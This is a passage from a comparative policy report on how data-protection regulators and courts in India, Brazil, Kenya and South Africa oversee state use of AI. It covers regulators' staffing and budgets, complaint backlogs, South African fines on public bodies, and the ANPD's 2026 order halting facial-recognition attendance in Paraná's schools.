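To see the differences in drafting, suppose a city's police run cameras that compare every passing face with a watch-list and store the images. São Paulo's Smart Sampa, which had more than 30,000 cameras in 2025 by the city's figures, is a real network of this type. The table shows which duties would bind the police. The entries in the South African column hold if no other law provides adequate safeguards and the public-safety argument fails.

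| Duty | India, from May 2027 | India, if the government names the force | Brazil | Kenya | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the data secure | Yes | No | Under the ordinance, as a principle | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the data accurate | No | No | Under the ordinance, officers review results that could harm rights | Yes | Yes |
| Collect no more than necessary | No | No | Under the ordinance, use must be necessary | Yes | Yes |
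| Delete old data | No | No | Not under the LGPD | Outside the floor | Yes |
| Give notice and access | No | No | Not under the LGPD | Outside the floor | Yes, with exceptions for policing |
| Study the risks before launch | No | No | ANPD must request a study; ordinance requires one for unlisted uses | Outside the floor | Yes, under regulations |

Suppose the software mistakes a man in a football crowd for a fugitive, as happened in Aracaju, and officers search him and let him go. In South Africa he could ask the police to correct the record and complain to the Information Regulator if they refused. In Kenya he could complain that the police had failed to keep accurate data, but he would have no clear right to see the file. In Brazil he could point to the officers' duty to review the match, but the ANPD could not sanction them under the LGPD for ignoring it. In India the Board could consider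 whether the police had kept his image secure, but not whether they had identified the right man. If the government had named the force in a notification, the Board could not consider the security of his image either.

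## Regulators' staff, money, independence and caseload

The value of a right to complain depends on the office that receives the complaint. By late 2026, the four regulators ranged from an Indian board with no members to a Kenyan office that had received more than 9,000 complaints. The table compares them, and dashes mark missing figures.

| | India: Data Protection Board | Brazil: ANPD | Kenya: ODPC | South Africa: Information Regulator |
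|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began work | Created in law November 2025, not working by November 2026 | November 2020 | November 2020 | December 2016 |
| Staff | No chairperson or members (November 2026) | 36 posts at creation; 213 temporary staff due in 2026; 200 career posts created | About 100 (June 2025) | — |
| Latest budget | 100 million rupees (2026–27) | Increased for 2026 | 860.3 million shillings (2024–25) | — |
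| Who appoints the heads | Central government | President, with approval in Congress | President, after recruitment by the Public Service Commission | President, on the National Assembly's recommendation |
| Term | Up to two years, renewable | Five years | Six years, once only | Up to five years, renewable |
| How they can lose office | Government removes them for listed causes, after a hearing | Final court conviction or disciplinary proceedings | For causes such as incompetence or gross misconduct | National Assembly finds misconduct, incapacity or incompetence |
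| Complaints received | — | — | 2,071 in 2024–25; 9,061 by January 2026 | — |
| Formal decisions | None | Sanction cases concluded: 3 in 2023, 6 in 2024, none in 2025 | 101 in 2024–25; 357 by January 2026 | — |
| Decisions against public bodies | None | Include warnings to the Health Ministry | No separate count | Include a 2023 fine on the justice department |

The Kenyan numbers come from the ODPC's own annual report, which the auditors printed with their findings in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*. The headcount is an estimate based on the auditors' finding that two disabled employees made up about 2 per cent of the workforce. That implies roughly 100 people, though rounding allows anything from 80 to 133.

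The ODPC's text gives 53 enforcement notices and seven penalty notices for the year, but its table of targets gives 16 and 20. The figure of 20 penalty notices is unlikely to be right for one year, because the commissioner gave the same number in January 2026 as the total since the Act began, according to Capital Business' *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (2026). The auditors' opinion covers the accounts, not these performance figures.

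### India's empty board

According to Hindustan Times, India's Data Protection Board still had no members in mid-November 2026, six months after the IT ministry (MeitY) advertised the seats in *Appointment to the post of Chairperson and other Members* (2026). The ministry issued a second notice in June. In August, Chaudhary judged in *India's Data Protection Board* (2026) that the selection committees were still collecting names. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported that on 14 November the government opened registration for consent managers, the intermediaries the Board is supposed to oversee.

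The law sets no deadline for the government to appoint the Board's members. Somani (2026) points out in *Compliance Without Court* that the main duties start in May 2027 whether or not the Board has any.

In South Africa, by contrast, the regulator's members took office in December 2016, three and a half years before most of POPIA came into force, so an office already existed when public bodies first had to comply.

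The Indian Board's budget has grown in the meantime. The IT ministry told a parliamentary committee that the Board was allocated 20 million rupees for 2024–25, 50 million for 2025–26 (later cut to 20 million) and 100 million for 2026–27, half of what the ministry had asked for. By the end of December 2025 the Board had spent nothing. The ministry said this was because the rules did not exist until November 2025, which reasonably explains the lack of spending before then but not the vacancies since.

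At the advertised salaries, the Board's chairperson and four members would be paid a total of 24.6 million rupees a year, about a quarter of its current allocation. The rest has to cover investigators, lawyers, engineers and the digital system the Board is meant to use for its cases. The same ministry has 10 billion rupees for the IndiaAI Mission, its programme to promote AI, and 2.69 billion rupees for its cyber-incident team. Panoptic put government facial-recognition systems, including planned ones, at 15.1 billion rupees, about 150 times the Board's budget.

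A regulator that cannot hear cases can leave people worse off than having no regulator, because judges may send them to it. In April 2026 a man asked the Madhya Pradesh High Court to stop Instagram from ending encrypted messaging. The government's lawyer objected that he should have gone to the Board first. Chaudhary reports that the judges agreed and gave him seven days to apply and the Board 15 days to decide, although the Board had nobody who could hear him or sign an order.

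That case concerned a private company, but a ministry could raise the same objection once its own duties begin. Indian courts make an exception where the alternative remedy does not work in practice, so a litigant who can show that the Board has no members has a good reply. Chaudhary suggests that judges who refer someone to the Board should let them return to court at once if the Board does not act.

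### Who chooses the heads and who pays

Indian officials will have a strong influence over who is chosen for the Board. Three of the five members of the committee that recommends a chairperson are serving officials: the Cabinet Secretary, who chairs it, and the heads of the legal affairs department and the IT ministry. The IT ministry's top official also chairs the committee that recommends the other Board members, which includes the legal affairs secretary and two experts.

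The advertised terms add to the government's influence. Applicants must be at least 55 and have held senior rank in government, a research or academic institution, or a large company. Members serve for at most two years. The Act allows reappointment, so a member who wants a second term will soon need the government's approval. SFLC.in's *Data Protection Board of India*, a critique by a digital-rights legal group, objects to this degree of executive control because the state will be the country's biggest processor of personal data. The ministry calls the Board an independent adjudicator, and former senior officials may know better than outsiders how to obtain files from a department. But a two-year term gives them little time to do so, and a ministry that expects to lose a case could wait for the member to leave.

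Kenya's president also appoints the data commissioner, but only after the Public Service Commission has run an open recruitment. The commissioner serves a single six-year term and, with no chance of reappointment, has less reason to please the president. The first commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, took office on 16 November 2020, so her term ran until November 2026 and the government now has its first chance to replace an experienced commissioner.

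The ODPC's weak point is its income, most of which comes from the Treasury through the state department for ICT and the digital economy, a public body that the ODPC regulates. Kassait reported that late payments had delayed the office's work in 2024–25, although it still spent almost its whole budget by the end of the year. About 6 per cent of its income came from levies, mainly the fees that organisations pay to register as holders of personal data. The levies do not depend on when the Treasury pays, but they are too small to cover the staff's salaries.

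In Brazil the president picks the ANPD's five directors and Congress approves them. The ANPD made its own decisions from the start, but according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), it was created with 36 posts and no permanent staff. All its employees were on loan from other public institutions, and the Presidency supplied its budget and offices. Employees who expect to return to a ministry may hesitate to investigate it, though the ANPD has issued warnings to the Health Ministry.

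The ANPD became a separate legal body in 2022. In January 2023 the government attached it to the justice ministry, which also oversees the federal police and later wrote the ordinance on police AI. The ministry replaced the Presidency as the provider of the ANPD's administrative support. A provisional measure made the ANPD a full regulatory agency in September 2025, and a law of February 2026 confirmed the change. Directors' terms rose from four years to five, and the law created 200 career posts for data-protection specialists. Another 213 temporary staff, with contracts of up to five years, should arrive in 2026.

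Borrowed staff also leave. The ANPD's turnover in 2025 was 27.6 per cent, below its own ceiling of 35 per cent. Sanction cases took an average of 609 days in 2024. If people leave at the 2025 rate evenly through the year, an official who opens a case has about a four in ten chance of leaving before it ends, and a successor then has to learn the file from the beginning. Career posts should reduce that loss more than temporary contracts.

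South Africa's Act gives the legislature most of the control over who serves on the Information Regulator. A committee drawn from the parties in the National Assembly nominates the regulator's five members, the Assembly approves them by a majority of all its members, and the president appoints them. Removing a member requires an Assembly committee to find misconduct, incapacity or incompetence, and the Assembly then to adopt a resolution. A governing party with a large enough majority could still control appointments and removals alone, but it would have to do so in public. The regulator's money has come through the justice department's section of the national budget, and that department is also the best-known public body the regulator has fined. The Act gives the regulator's staff a second job, handling complaints about access to official records.

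### How a backlog grows

When an office has a backlog of complaints, hiring enough staff to keep up with new ones does not clear it. Suppose an office receives 2,000 complaints a year and can investigate 1,500. After four years, 2,000 complaints are waiting, and a new one waits 16 months. If the office then hires enough people to investigate 2,000 a year, the backlog stops growing but does not shrink, and each new complaint still waits a year. To clear the backlog within two years, the office would have to investigate 3,000 complaints a year, twice its original capacity. After that, it would need only two-thirds of those staff. Temporary staff therefore suit this problem, and Brazil's five-year contracts are about the right length.

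Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, concluded three of its nine open sanction cases in 2023, after an average of 474 days. In 2024 it concluded six of seven, after an average of 609 days, and in 2025 it concluded none. The target was to reduce the average from a baseline of 288 days. These times run from the formal charge to the first ruling, so they exclude the earlier investigation and any later appeal.

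The jump in 2024 looks worse than it was, because all six cases were left over from earlier years. An office's average gets longer in a year when it clears its oldest files, and can stay short if it takes only new, easy cases and leaves the old ones open. The number of open cases and the age of the oldest would be a better guide than the average.

Kenya's ODPC appears to have almost no backlog. It received 2,071 complaints in the year to June 2025 and classed 1,988 as resolved. The other 83 had arrived near the end of the year and were still under investigation. But it issued only 101 determinations, its formal decisions on complaints, so about 95 per cent of the resolved complaints ended some other way.

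The longer record is similar. Kassait's totals for January 2026 were 9,061 complaints, 357 determinations and 84 cases settled through mediation or similar means. Even if every determination dealt with a single complaint, about 8,600 complaints were still open or had ended without a determination or a settlement. Her totals do not show how many of those complainants got what they wanted, withdrew, complained about something outside the Act or heard nothing more. A complaint can end well without a determination, for example when a phone call makes a company delete someone's number, but closing a file for lack of evidence is a poor result if the organisation holds the evidence.

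People who did get a determination had reasonable odds of compensation, since the ODPC made 184 compensation orders, about one for every two determinations. It also issued 134 enforcement notices. These totals don't separate public bodies from companies, so they don't show how often Kenyans won complaints against the state.

Some of the growth in complaints comes from the regulator's own outreach. In 2024–25 the ODPC received an extra 42 million shillings for public awareness, equal to a fifth of its pay bill, and ran campaigns in 22 counties. By April 2026 it had seven regional offices and staff in nine public-service centres, according to the ODPC's *Data Bulletin* (2026). This makes it easier for people far from Nairobi to complain, which the fire-alarm model of oversight needs. It also adds to the backlog unless the office hires investigators at the same pace, and in 2024–25 it recruited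 12 people across the whole organisation.

### Whose complaint comes first

When an office cannot investigate everything, how it chooses cases determines whether it investigates the state's systems. A complaint that a lender texted a customer's relatives needs a screenshot and a letter to the lender. A complaint about a police camera network needs documents that the police hold, an engineer who can test the matching software, and perhaps a legal argument over whether the Act applies. An office that measures itself by the number of complaints it closes will favor complaints like the one about the lender. The ODPC's target for 2024–25 was to resolve every complaint it received, with each counted equally.

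The ODPC can get round this by opening investigations without a complaint. It exceeded its target for investigations that year because, it said, it had stepped in where large amounts of personal data were at risk. India's Board can act only on cases that others bring to it. The Wadhwani Foundation's *Why India’s Data Protection Board requires more scaffolding* criticises this because people who do not know their rights will not complain.

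The Board may receive a great many cases. Somani notes that the Indian rules set no minimum size for a reportable leak, so an organisation that loses ten records must tell the Board within 72 hours, just like one that loses ten million. The Board must finish an inquiry within six months but can extend this by up to three months at a time if it records its reasons, according to *FAQs on Data Protection Board*, a guide from DSCI, an Indian industry body for data security. Such deadlines help complainants with simple cases, but a new five-member office with thousands of small leak reports would find them hardest to meet in the cases that need the most work.

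Every two years, Brazil's ANPD publishes a list of its priorities and the method it used to choose them. The 2024–25 list had four themes: people's rights over their data, children online, facial recognition, and the automated copying of data from websites. The rights theme targeted public bodies, along with digital platforms, banks and telecoms companies. The ANPD carried out 45 inspections or similar actions under that theme, against a target of ten, and 27 under the facial-recognition theme. Researchers had counted 376 active public facial-recognition projects in April 2025, so the 27 actions could have reached at most about 7 per cent of them, and fewer if some concerned private operators.

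Outsiders can hold a regulator to a published list of priorities, but a new law can displace them. In September 2025 the government made the ANPD responsible for children's safety on digital platforms. The agency postponed one unfinished item from its list to the next two years and rewrote its plan for new regulations to make room for the subject. It completed six of the nine tasks on the priority list and neither of the two regulatory publications due in 2025. The new law came too late in the year to explain all of these delays, but the new work is mostly about private platforms and uses the same staff who would inspect a city's cameras.

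### Whether more money has meant more action against the state

India provides the simplest evidence that funding alone does not enable a regulator to hear complaints. The Board's allocation rose fivefold in two years, but its output stayed at zero.

In Kenya, more money has come with more formal decisions. The ODPC's budget grew from 11 million shillings at the start to nearly 80 times that by 2024–25. That year covers about a fifth of the time between the office's opening and January 2026, but accounts for 28 per cent of its determinations and, on the higher of the two published counts, 40 per cent of its enforcement notices. The office received 23 per cent of its complaints that year, so it was deciding a larger share of what came in than in the rest of the period.

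The evidence on public bodies is thinner. The ODPC audited 31 of them that year, one more than planned, but only 15 private organisations against a target of 20, because some companies could not afford the accredited auditors. So the office is willing to examine the state, and public bodies are easier to audit than small firms. But an audit is much weaker than an order, and the ODPC does not publish a breakdown of its notices that would show how many audits led to one. Publishing it would cost the office almost nothing.

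The ODPC spent only a quarter of its money on staff in 2024–25 and about two thirds on goods and services. If it cut back on events and campaigns, it could pay for many more investigators the following year without a larger budget. The ODPC listed the loss of data-protection experts to industry as a risk, so raising salaries may help its casework more than increasing its total budget.

Brazil's record suggests that a regulator can enforce the law before it is well funded. The ANPD warned the Health Ministry while it still had no permanent staff, and its worst year for concluding sanction cases was 2025, when it had gained agency status and a new mission. It also did not use all its resources, completing only 35 per cent of the purchases in its 2025 plan, although several more were close to signature.

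The ANPD's new staff will provide a better test than anything so far of whether it was short of people. It concluded no sanction cases in 2025 and took 27 actions on facial recognition over two years. If those numbers rise while its child-safety work also grows, it was short of people. If the new staff work mainly on platforms, the state's cameras will be no better supervised than before, even though the regulator will be several times larger.

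## What happens when a regulator sanctions its own state

South Africa's Information Regulator and Brazil's ANPD have both acted against public bodies. The South African regulator imposes fines. The ANPD cannot fine a public body, but in August 2026 it ordered the state of Paraná to stop using facial recognition to take attendance in its public schools. The system covered about a million children.

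### Three South African fines

The three South African cases were about a hack, exam results in newspapers and an employee's details on a website, not AI. They show how a fine on a public body works, because the Regulator would have to use the same procedure against a public body over its use of facial recognition. The Regulator first issues an enforcement notice. If the public body does not comply, the Regulator can issue an infringement notice, which sets the fine. The body can then pay, ask to pay in instalments or choose a criminal trial.

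Hackers got into the justice department's systems in September 2021. The Regulator found that the department had let the licences for its antivirus and intrusion-detection software lapse. In May 2023 it gave the department 31 days to prove that it had renewed the licences and had begun to discipline the officials responsible. The department did not, and in July 2023 the Regulator fined it 5 million rand, half the legal maximum. More than three years later, the fine was still in dispute.

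The Regulator fined the Department of Basic Education the same amount in December 2024, but lost the dispute. For years the department had published school-leaving exam results in newspapers, listing pupils by examination number without their names. The High Court allowed this in a 2022 order, made by agreement in a case that included the Regulator. But in 2024 the Regulator concluded that the practice infringed pupils' privacy. Its enforcement notice of 6 November ordered the department to stop, to get consent in future and to redesign its numbering. The Regulator imposed the fine 47 days later.

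The High Court in Pretoria set aside both notices on 12 December 2025, for reasons set out in the law firm Michalsons' digest of the judgment. The Regulator had argued that examination numbers follow the seating order, so a pupil who remembered her own number and where her classmates sat could work out their results. The court called this a "poorly constructed thought experiment" with no evidence behind it. It held that information is personal only if it identifies someone "without more". The department could go on publishing the results, and the Regulator had to pay the department's legal costs.

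The Regulator's theory had some plausibility, since classmates may well remember where they sat. But it went to court without evidence it could have gathered by asking pupils at a few schools whether they had identified anyone. A regulator with little money can't afford many cases in which it pays both sides' lawyers.

The judgment could also matter for AI. A ministry might argue that the string of numbers software makes from a face identifies nobody until someone compares it with a database. That argument should fail in South Africa, because POPIA expressly lists biometric information as personal information and the ministry would normally hold the database itself. The argument might be stronger for systems that score people under a case number.

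Blouberg, a rural municipality in Limpopo province, ignored the enforcement notice and then the infringement notice, which fined it 500,000 rand for putting one employee's details online. When a fine goes unpaid, POPIA lets the Information Regulator file a certified statement of the amount with a court, and the statement then has the force of a civil judgment. The Regulator reported that a judge in Polokwane considered the fine excessive and cut it to 250,000 rand in early April 2026. The judge reduced it because the breach affected one person, the municipality had removed the details and this was its first violation.

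A large fine for unlawful AI use would be easier to defend because a camera network or a welfare check would affect far more than one person. The discount for a first violation would help almost every public body, because a regulator that completes few cases rarely reaches the same body twice.

The three fines came to 10.5 million rand, of which a court has confirmed 250,000. The two national departments contested their notices, while the small municipality did not respond. This fits what one would expect when a defendant has government lawyers and nothing to lose by waiting, though three cases are too few to show that fines work only on the weak. The municipality, Blouberg, had already taken down the employee's details before it was fined, and the Regulator said it pursued the case to deter others.

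### Warnings in Brazil

The LGPD's main fine is up to 2 per cent of a private company's revenue, capped at 50 million reais per breach, and a ministry has no revenue in that sense. Under the law, authorities other than the ANPD punish individual officials, using the general statutes on civil-service discipline and misconduct in office. An official who buys an unlawful system can therefore face consequences in principle.

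The difference between companies and the state has become sharp as the ANPD has begun to impose large fines. On 25 August 2026, three weeks after its order to Paraná, the ANPD (2026) announced that it had fined TikTok 153.7 million reais for failing to protect children's data. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also committed to a plan to correct the breaches.

A warning under the LGPD is stronger than a British reprimand because it comes with a deadline for corrective measures. Warnings to one public body show little sign of changing how others behave. The ANPD (2022) investigated the education secretariat of the Federal District, the area around Brasília, over a security incident, and the case ended in warnings in early 2024. A year later, Paraná's education secretariat still could not produce a basic record of how it used pupils' data.

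Milder instructions often go unanswered too. In June 2026 the ANPD was considering sanction cases against 21 organisations that had not followed its instructions to name a data-protection officer and give the public a way to contact them, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026). These are among the easiest duties in the law to meet. The 21 included companies as well as public bodies, so it is not only the state that fails to respond, but a company that ignores the ANPD risks a fine.

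### How Paraná came to photograph its pupils

Paraná's education secretariat, which runs the state's schools, built the attendance system with Celepar, the state-owned IT company, and Valid, a private contractor. The matching software came from the Slovak company Innovatrics, according to SC Media's *Brazil’s data authority orders halt to facial recognition in Paraná schools* (2026). Schools enrolled each pupil with three photographs. *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad* (Schmidt and Coelho, 2026) describes how a teacher then photographed the class with a phone app. The software compared the faces with the enrolled ones and recorded who was present.

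It is unclear when the system started. The person who complained to the ANPD said it began as a pilot in 2021. The secretariat gave May 2023 in one answer and August 2023 in another, although its own impact assessment dates from January 2021. On 8 May 2023 the state's education secretary signed a resolution that made the system permanent. Schools had to enrol every pupil, and teachers could take the register by hand only when the network or the equipment failed.

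The secretariat told the ANPD that the scheme covered 2,136 institutions and about a million pupils in 2021, but gave no later figures. The Pulitzer Center reported that the scheme had covered more than 1,700 schools since 2023 and scanned up to a million children a day.

The complaint reached the ANPD in 2024 and drew on a study in which university researchers interviewed teachers. The ANPD asked the state for documents, and on 11 September 2024 its monitoring staff recorded that the state had not sent them. The ANPD opened a formal inspection on 13 December, partly because of this refusal and partly because children's biometric data was on its published list of priorities for 2024–25.

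The inspectors sent questions on 20 January 2025 and received partial answers on 7 February. They wrote again on 14 March and, after repeated requests, received the remaining answers on 2 July. The secretariat never supplied the record of data processing.

The order came 599 days after the inspection opened. The state's slow replies account for about 200 of those days, but the other 398 passed after the ANPD received the state's last answers. The inspectors had begun their analysis by October 2025, when they consulted a Spanish regulator's study on disguising personal data. The ANPD's staff turnover and its new work on digital platforms may have added to the delay. Meanwhile, the system could run for most of another school year and into the next.

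### The ANPD's reasoning

In a technical note of about 50 pages, the ANPD (2026) objected mainly that the system had no adequate legal basis. Under the LGPD, a public body may use ordinary personal data to carry out a policy based on a contract or agreement. Biometric data is in a stricter class, and a policy that uses it must be based on a law or regulation.

The secretariat had offered several legal grounds. One applies only to ordinary data. Another, the LGPD's article on children, adds protections but does not authorise the use of data. The secretariat also argued that it had to use the data to meet a legal obligation. The ANPD replied that the 2023 resolution required pupils to register their faces, but that no law required the state to collect the facial data.

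The secretariat could then rely only on the public-policy ground and a resolution signed by its own head. The ANPD held that this was not enough, because it would let the same officials write the rule and run the system it authorised, and widen or narrow it as they liked. The argument closely resembles the legality part of India's Puttaswamy test, and the ANPD applied it to a system that no court had yet ruled on.

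Parents had also signed a form authorising the use of their child's image and records. The ANPD considered the form misleading because it suggested that parents had a choice, when the secretariat was relying on legal grounds that need no consent.

The ANPD added that the system would be disproportionate even if the resolution were a valid basis. Its best evidence was the resolution's own exception for network failures, because if a teacher can take the register by hand when the internet is down, facial recognition is not indispensable. Paraná had already moved its registers online, so the scheme did not replace paper. The teachers' union also argued that the usual methods were sufficient.

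The secretariat's main argument was that the software saved time in class. This is a real benefit if a teacher takes the register several times a day, and a prior trial could have measured it. The secretariat produced no study from after the launch. When asked about less intrusive methods, it said that facial recognition was highly efficient. It also said that the system could help to spot strangers, dangerous objects and risky behaviour. This weakened its position, because these are surveillance purposes that it had not disclosed to parents.

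Accuracy was also a concern because children's faces change. The technical note cites a study in which software recognised 98.5 per cent of children from photographs taken two years earlier, but only 71.3 per cent from photographs taken eight years earlier. In a class of 30, the software would miss about one child every two registers at the higher rate, and eight or nine per register at the lower rate. A school could avoid most of this decline by taking new photographs every year, and Innovatrics's software may perform differently. But the ANPD found no evidence that anyone had independently tested the system on children. A missed face can cost a family money, since Bolsa Família, Brazil's main cash benefit for poor households, depends partly on school attendance.

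The inspectors also criticised the secretariat's plan to keep the biometric data for as long as a pupil stayed enrolled, which could be 14 years. The impact assessment had not changed since January 2021. It listed security measures in general terms and omitted who had access and how the state checked that contractors deleted the photographs.

The ANPD reached these conclusions almost entirely from documents. It did not need to test the software, because the LGPD requires organisations that use data to prove that they comply. When the secretariat failed to show that it had audited the system, the ANPD concluded that it had not. It treated the missing record of data processing as obstruction, a serious breach in its own right. The secretariat had earlier gained time by withholding documents, but the missing documents now counted against it.

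The ANPD also saved work by reusing its own analysis. Several long passages come from a 2025 note on football clubs that register the faces of their supporters, including children. A regulator that has carefully analyzed facial recognition once can apply much of that analysis to the next case, even against a different kind of body.

### The stop order

The ANPD's superintendent of inspection signed *Despacho Decisório nº 2/2026/SFI* (2026) on 4 August 2026, and the agency published it two days later. The decision suspended every step of the processing at once, from taking the photographs to comparing and sharing them. The secretariat also had to make its contractors and their subcontractors stop, and it may not resume the processing until the ANPD decides otherwise.

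The secretariat had ten working days to prove that it had complied. It had to submit:

- a formal declaration signed by a competent public official;
- a technical report that names each affected system, database, school and contractor, and gives the date and time when the facial recognition went off;
- copies of the instructions to the contractors, with confirmation where possible.

An inspector can check such a file at a desk, without visiting 2,000 schools. A false declaration would also expose the official who signed it, while a vague assurance from "the secretariat" would expose no one. The requirement to cover the whole chain of contractors matters more because the state is privatising Celepar. *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* (Queiroz, 2026) asks how the state will supervise a private Celepar when it struggled to show that it controlled the data while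 it owned the company.

The order does not require the state to delete the biometric data it already holds. The secretariat must list the databases and say how it has blocked or preserved them. Keeping the data makes sense while the case continues, since the files are evidence, but they could still leak.

The ANPD's choice of legal route mattered as much as the content of its order. A suspension imposed as a sanction has a time limit and must follow a milder sanction in the same case. The Paraná order is a preventive measure under the ANPD's own inspection rules, so it has no fixed end date and needs no earlier sanction. The ANPD justified it with the reasoning courts use for interim orders. The breach looked likely, and waiting would do harm because schools collected more data every day and enrolled new children every year.

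The ANPD's inspection rules list four preventive measures: publishing information, issuing a notice, asking for correction or a report, and agreeing a compliance plan. They do not list suspension, so the ANPD relied on the request for a report and on a clause that allows other suitable measures. Paraná could argue in court that the ANPD may not use its own rules to bypass the steps Congress set for suspension. The ANPD would have a good answer, since Brazil's general law on administrative procedure lets any authority take precautionary measures against an imminent risk. The secretariat could appeal within ten working days, but it had to file the appeal with the superintendent who had signed the order.

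The secretariat faces only modest consequences if it disobeys the order. The ANPD can adopt further measures and treat the disobedience as an aggravating factor in a sanction case, but aggravating factors mainly increase fines, and the ANPD cannot fine the secretariat. Compliance counts in the secretariat's favour, though that may matter little.

Queiroz reported on 3 December 2026 that the ANPD had since opened that sanction case and that the state had until 15 December to present its defence. The ANPD had already sent the file to its sanctions unit in the August order, so the new case does not indicate that Paraná disobeyed. If the case takes as long as the ANPD's average in 2024, it will end around August 2028. Without the preventive measure, the cameras could have stayed in use until then.

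### The prosecutors' case and compensation

State prosecutors sued the state government in April 2025, before the ANPD issued its order, asking for 15 million reais in compensation and an end to the system, according to Privacy International's *Prosecution asks the government of Paraná to be condemned for facial recognition*. Ramiro (2026), in *Brazil's Data Protection Agency Faces Landmark Test on Kids and Facial Recognition*, describes the lawsuit as a result of press reports in March 2026, but prosecutors had filed it 11 months earlier. He also presents the ANPD's order as an outcome of the court proceedings. The ANPD's inspection opened four months before the lawsuit and arose from a separate complaint, although the court's request for the agency's view and the press coverage may have sped it up.

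The prosecutors relied on many of the same principles as the ANPD. They argued that the enrolment forms mentioned attendance but did not tell parents that the school would record it using their child's facial biometrics. The case was still pending when Ramiro wrote in August 2026, 16 months after it began, so the regulator ordered the system to stop before the court had ruled.

The two proceedings can help each other. The ANPD sent its technical note to the prosecutors, who can now put a specialist regulator's findings before the judge. The prosecutors can seek damages, whereas the ANPD cannot impose a financial penalty on the state. Their claim exceeds the 12.1 million reais that the contract with Valid had reached, a figure Queiroz takes from the research centre InternetLab. The suit also names Valid as a defendant. But damages for harm to the public usually go to a public fund, so the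 state could be paying money into another public account, as it would with a fine.

Kenya's ODPC can order a company or public body to compensate the person it harmed. Because the money goes to that person, the state is not paying itself, and someone outside government has a reason to insist on payment. The ODPC does not publish how many of its orders were against the state. Collecting from a ministry is harder than collecting from a company because Kenyan law does not let creditors seize government property. Someone with an unpaid court award against the government has to go back to court for an order compelling the responsible official to pay. An ODPC award against a ministry would probably face the same obstacle.

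The Act also allows the ODPC to issue enforcement notices and impose fines of up to 5 million shillings. That maximum is about 0.6 per cent of the ODPC's annual budget, so it would have little effect on a ministry's finances. Disobeying an enforcement notice, however, is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, which puts at least some of the risk on individuals.

### Fines, warnings and stop orders compared

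| Measure | Work and cost for the regulator | Time | Effect on the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine (South Africa) | Two notices, then court proceedings; the other side's costs if it loses | 13 months from notice to defeat in the exam case; more than three years without a result in the justice case | None on the exam results; Blouberg had removed the data before the court ruled |
| Warning (Brazil) | A full sanction case after the inspection | 609 days on average in 2024, from charge to first ruling | A deadline for corrections, while the system keeps running |
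| Stop order (Brazil) | An inspection based on documents | 599 days from the start of the inspection | The agency must cease processing until the regulator decides otherwise |

Preparing the stop order took at least as long as deciding the average sanction case, but the order still saved time because it came before the sanction case instead of after it. A warning to Paraná would have taken about 1,200 days at these speeds, because it would have needed the same inspection and then a second proceeding. The ANPD could have saved more time by acting in September 2024, when the state first failed to send its documents. A short order suspending the system until the documents arrived would have needed little analysis, and the million pupils would have been subject to the system for nearly two years less.

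The order binds only Paraná. Ramiro writes that many Brazilian states use facial recognition for attendance, and expects the decision to have effects nationwide. Its legal argument applies to any state whose system rests on a secretary's resolution. In 2026 the federal education ministry also advised schools against the technology in non-binding guidelines. But if a state ignored both the order and the guidelines, the regulator would have to inspect it separately.

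Paraná's system was also easy to switch off, because teachers could go back to taking the register by hand the same day and no child lost anything. The ANPD could not have used this power on a police camera network, which the LGPD largely excludes. It could suspend a welfare system, but halting the identity check that releases a pension might stop the payments too. A regulator could deal with that by ordering the agency to keep paying everyone and suspending only the agency's power to refuse or cancel payments based on the software's result.

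## Courts: fast orders and slow judgments

Disputes over police cameras usually go to the courts, because the data laws largely exempt the police but the constitution still binds them. Courts in the four countries have halted some state systems within days and left other cases undecided for years. In Paraná, the regulator stopped a system while the prosecutors' lawsuit was still waiting for a ruling.

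### Who may sue

Courts traditionally hear cases only from people who can show that the state has harmed them personally. That rule would block most cases about surveillance, since the police rarely tell people that software has compared their faces with a list. All four countries have relaxed the rule.

In India, anyone acting in good faith can bring a public-interest petition for people who cannot easily sue. The petition can go to a state's High Court or, if a fundamental right is at stake, straight to the Supreme Court under Article 32 of the constitution. On 28 July 2026, A. A. Rahim, a member of the upper house of Parliament, filed an Article 32 petition challenging facial recognition at Jantar Mantar (Rahim 2026, *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*). He had to show very little about himself. He did not say that a camera had recorded him. He declared that he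 had no personal interest, that the people affected were numerous and in no position to sue, and that he would pay any costs the court imposed. The Data Protection Board could not take such a complaint from him.

Kenya's constitution lets people sue on behalf of others, for a group or in the public interest, and the state may not charge a fee for starting such a case. Section 38 of South Africa's constitution allows similar suits. In a 2009 case brought by the environmental group Biowatch, South Africa's Constitutional Court also held that a private party that sues the state over a constitutional right and loses normally does not have to pay the state's legal costs.

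Brazil relies more on publicly paid lawyers. Prosecutors, public defenders and associations that have existed for at least a year can bring a public civil action for everyone affected. Any voter can bring a citizens' action (*ação popular*) against an unlawful official act, and pays no costs unless the suit is in bad faith. Only listed bodies, such as the bar association and parties with seats in Congress, can challenge a law directly in the Supreme Federal Court.

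### Interim orders and final judgments

A final judgment decides the case after both sides have filed evidence and argued. An interim order is temporary and comes before that. Before granting one, the judge asks whether the claimant has a plausible case, whether waiting would do harm that is hard to reverse, and usually which side would lose more from a mistake. A judge can do this from the written filings in a few days.

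When an Indian court "issues notice", it tells the other side to answer the petition. The AI system keeps running in the meantime, though notice is easy to confuse with an interim order.

Governments can often get an interim order lifted as quickly as the claimant obtained it. In Brazil they can appeal, or ask the president of the higher court to suspend the order on the grounds that it seriously threatens public order, health, safety or the economy. The president can suspend it without deciding whether the AI system is lawful.

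### Three Brazilian orders

On 17 April 2020 President Jair Bolsonaro issued a provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law at once but lapses if Congress does not approve it. It required phone companies to give the names, numbers and addresses of all their customers to IBGE, the national statistics agency, which wanted to interview people by phone during the pandemic. The bar association and several political parties challenged it in the Supreme Federal Court. Justice Rosa Weber suspended the measure on 24 April, and the full court confirmed her order by ten votes to one on 7 May.

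The justices could see from the measure's text that it described the purpose vaguely and set no adequate security requirements, so they did not have to find that IBGE would misuse the data. The measure promised an impact assessment, but only after the agency had started using the data. Congress let the measure lapse that August. IBGE still ran a national Covid survey by phone from May, which suggests that it did not need every subscriber's details.

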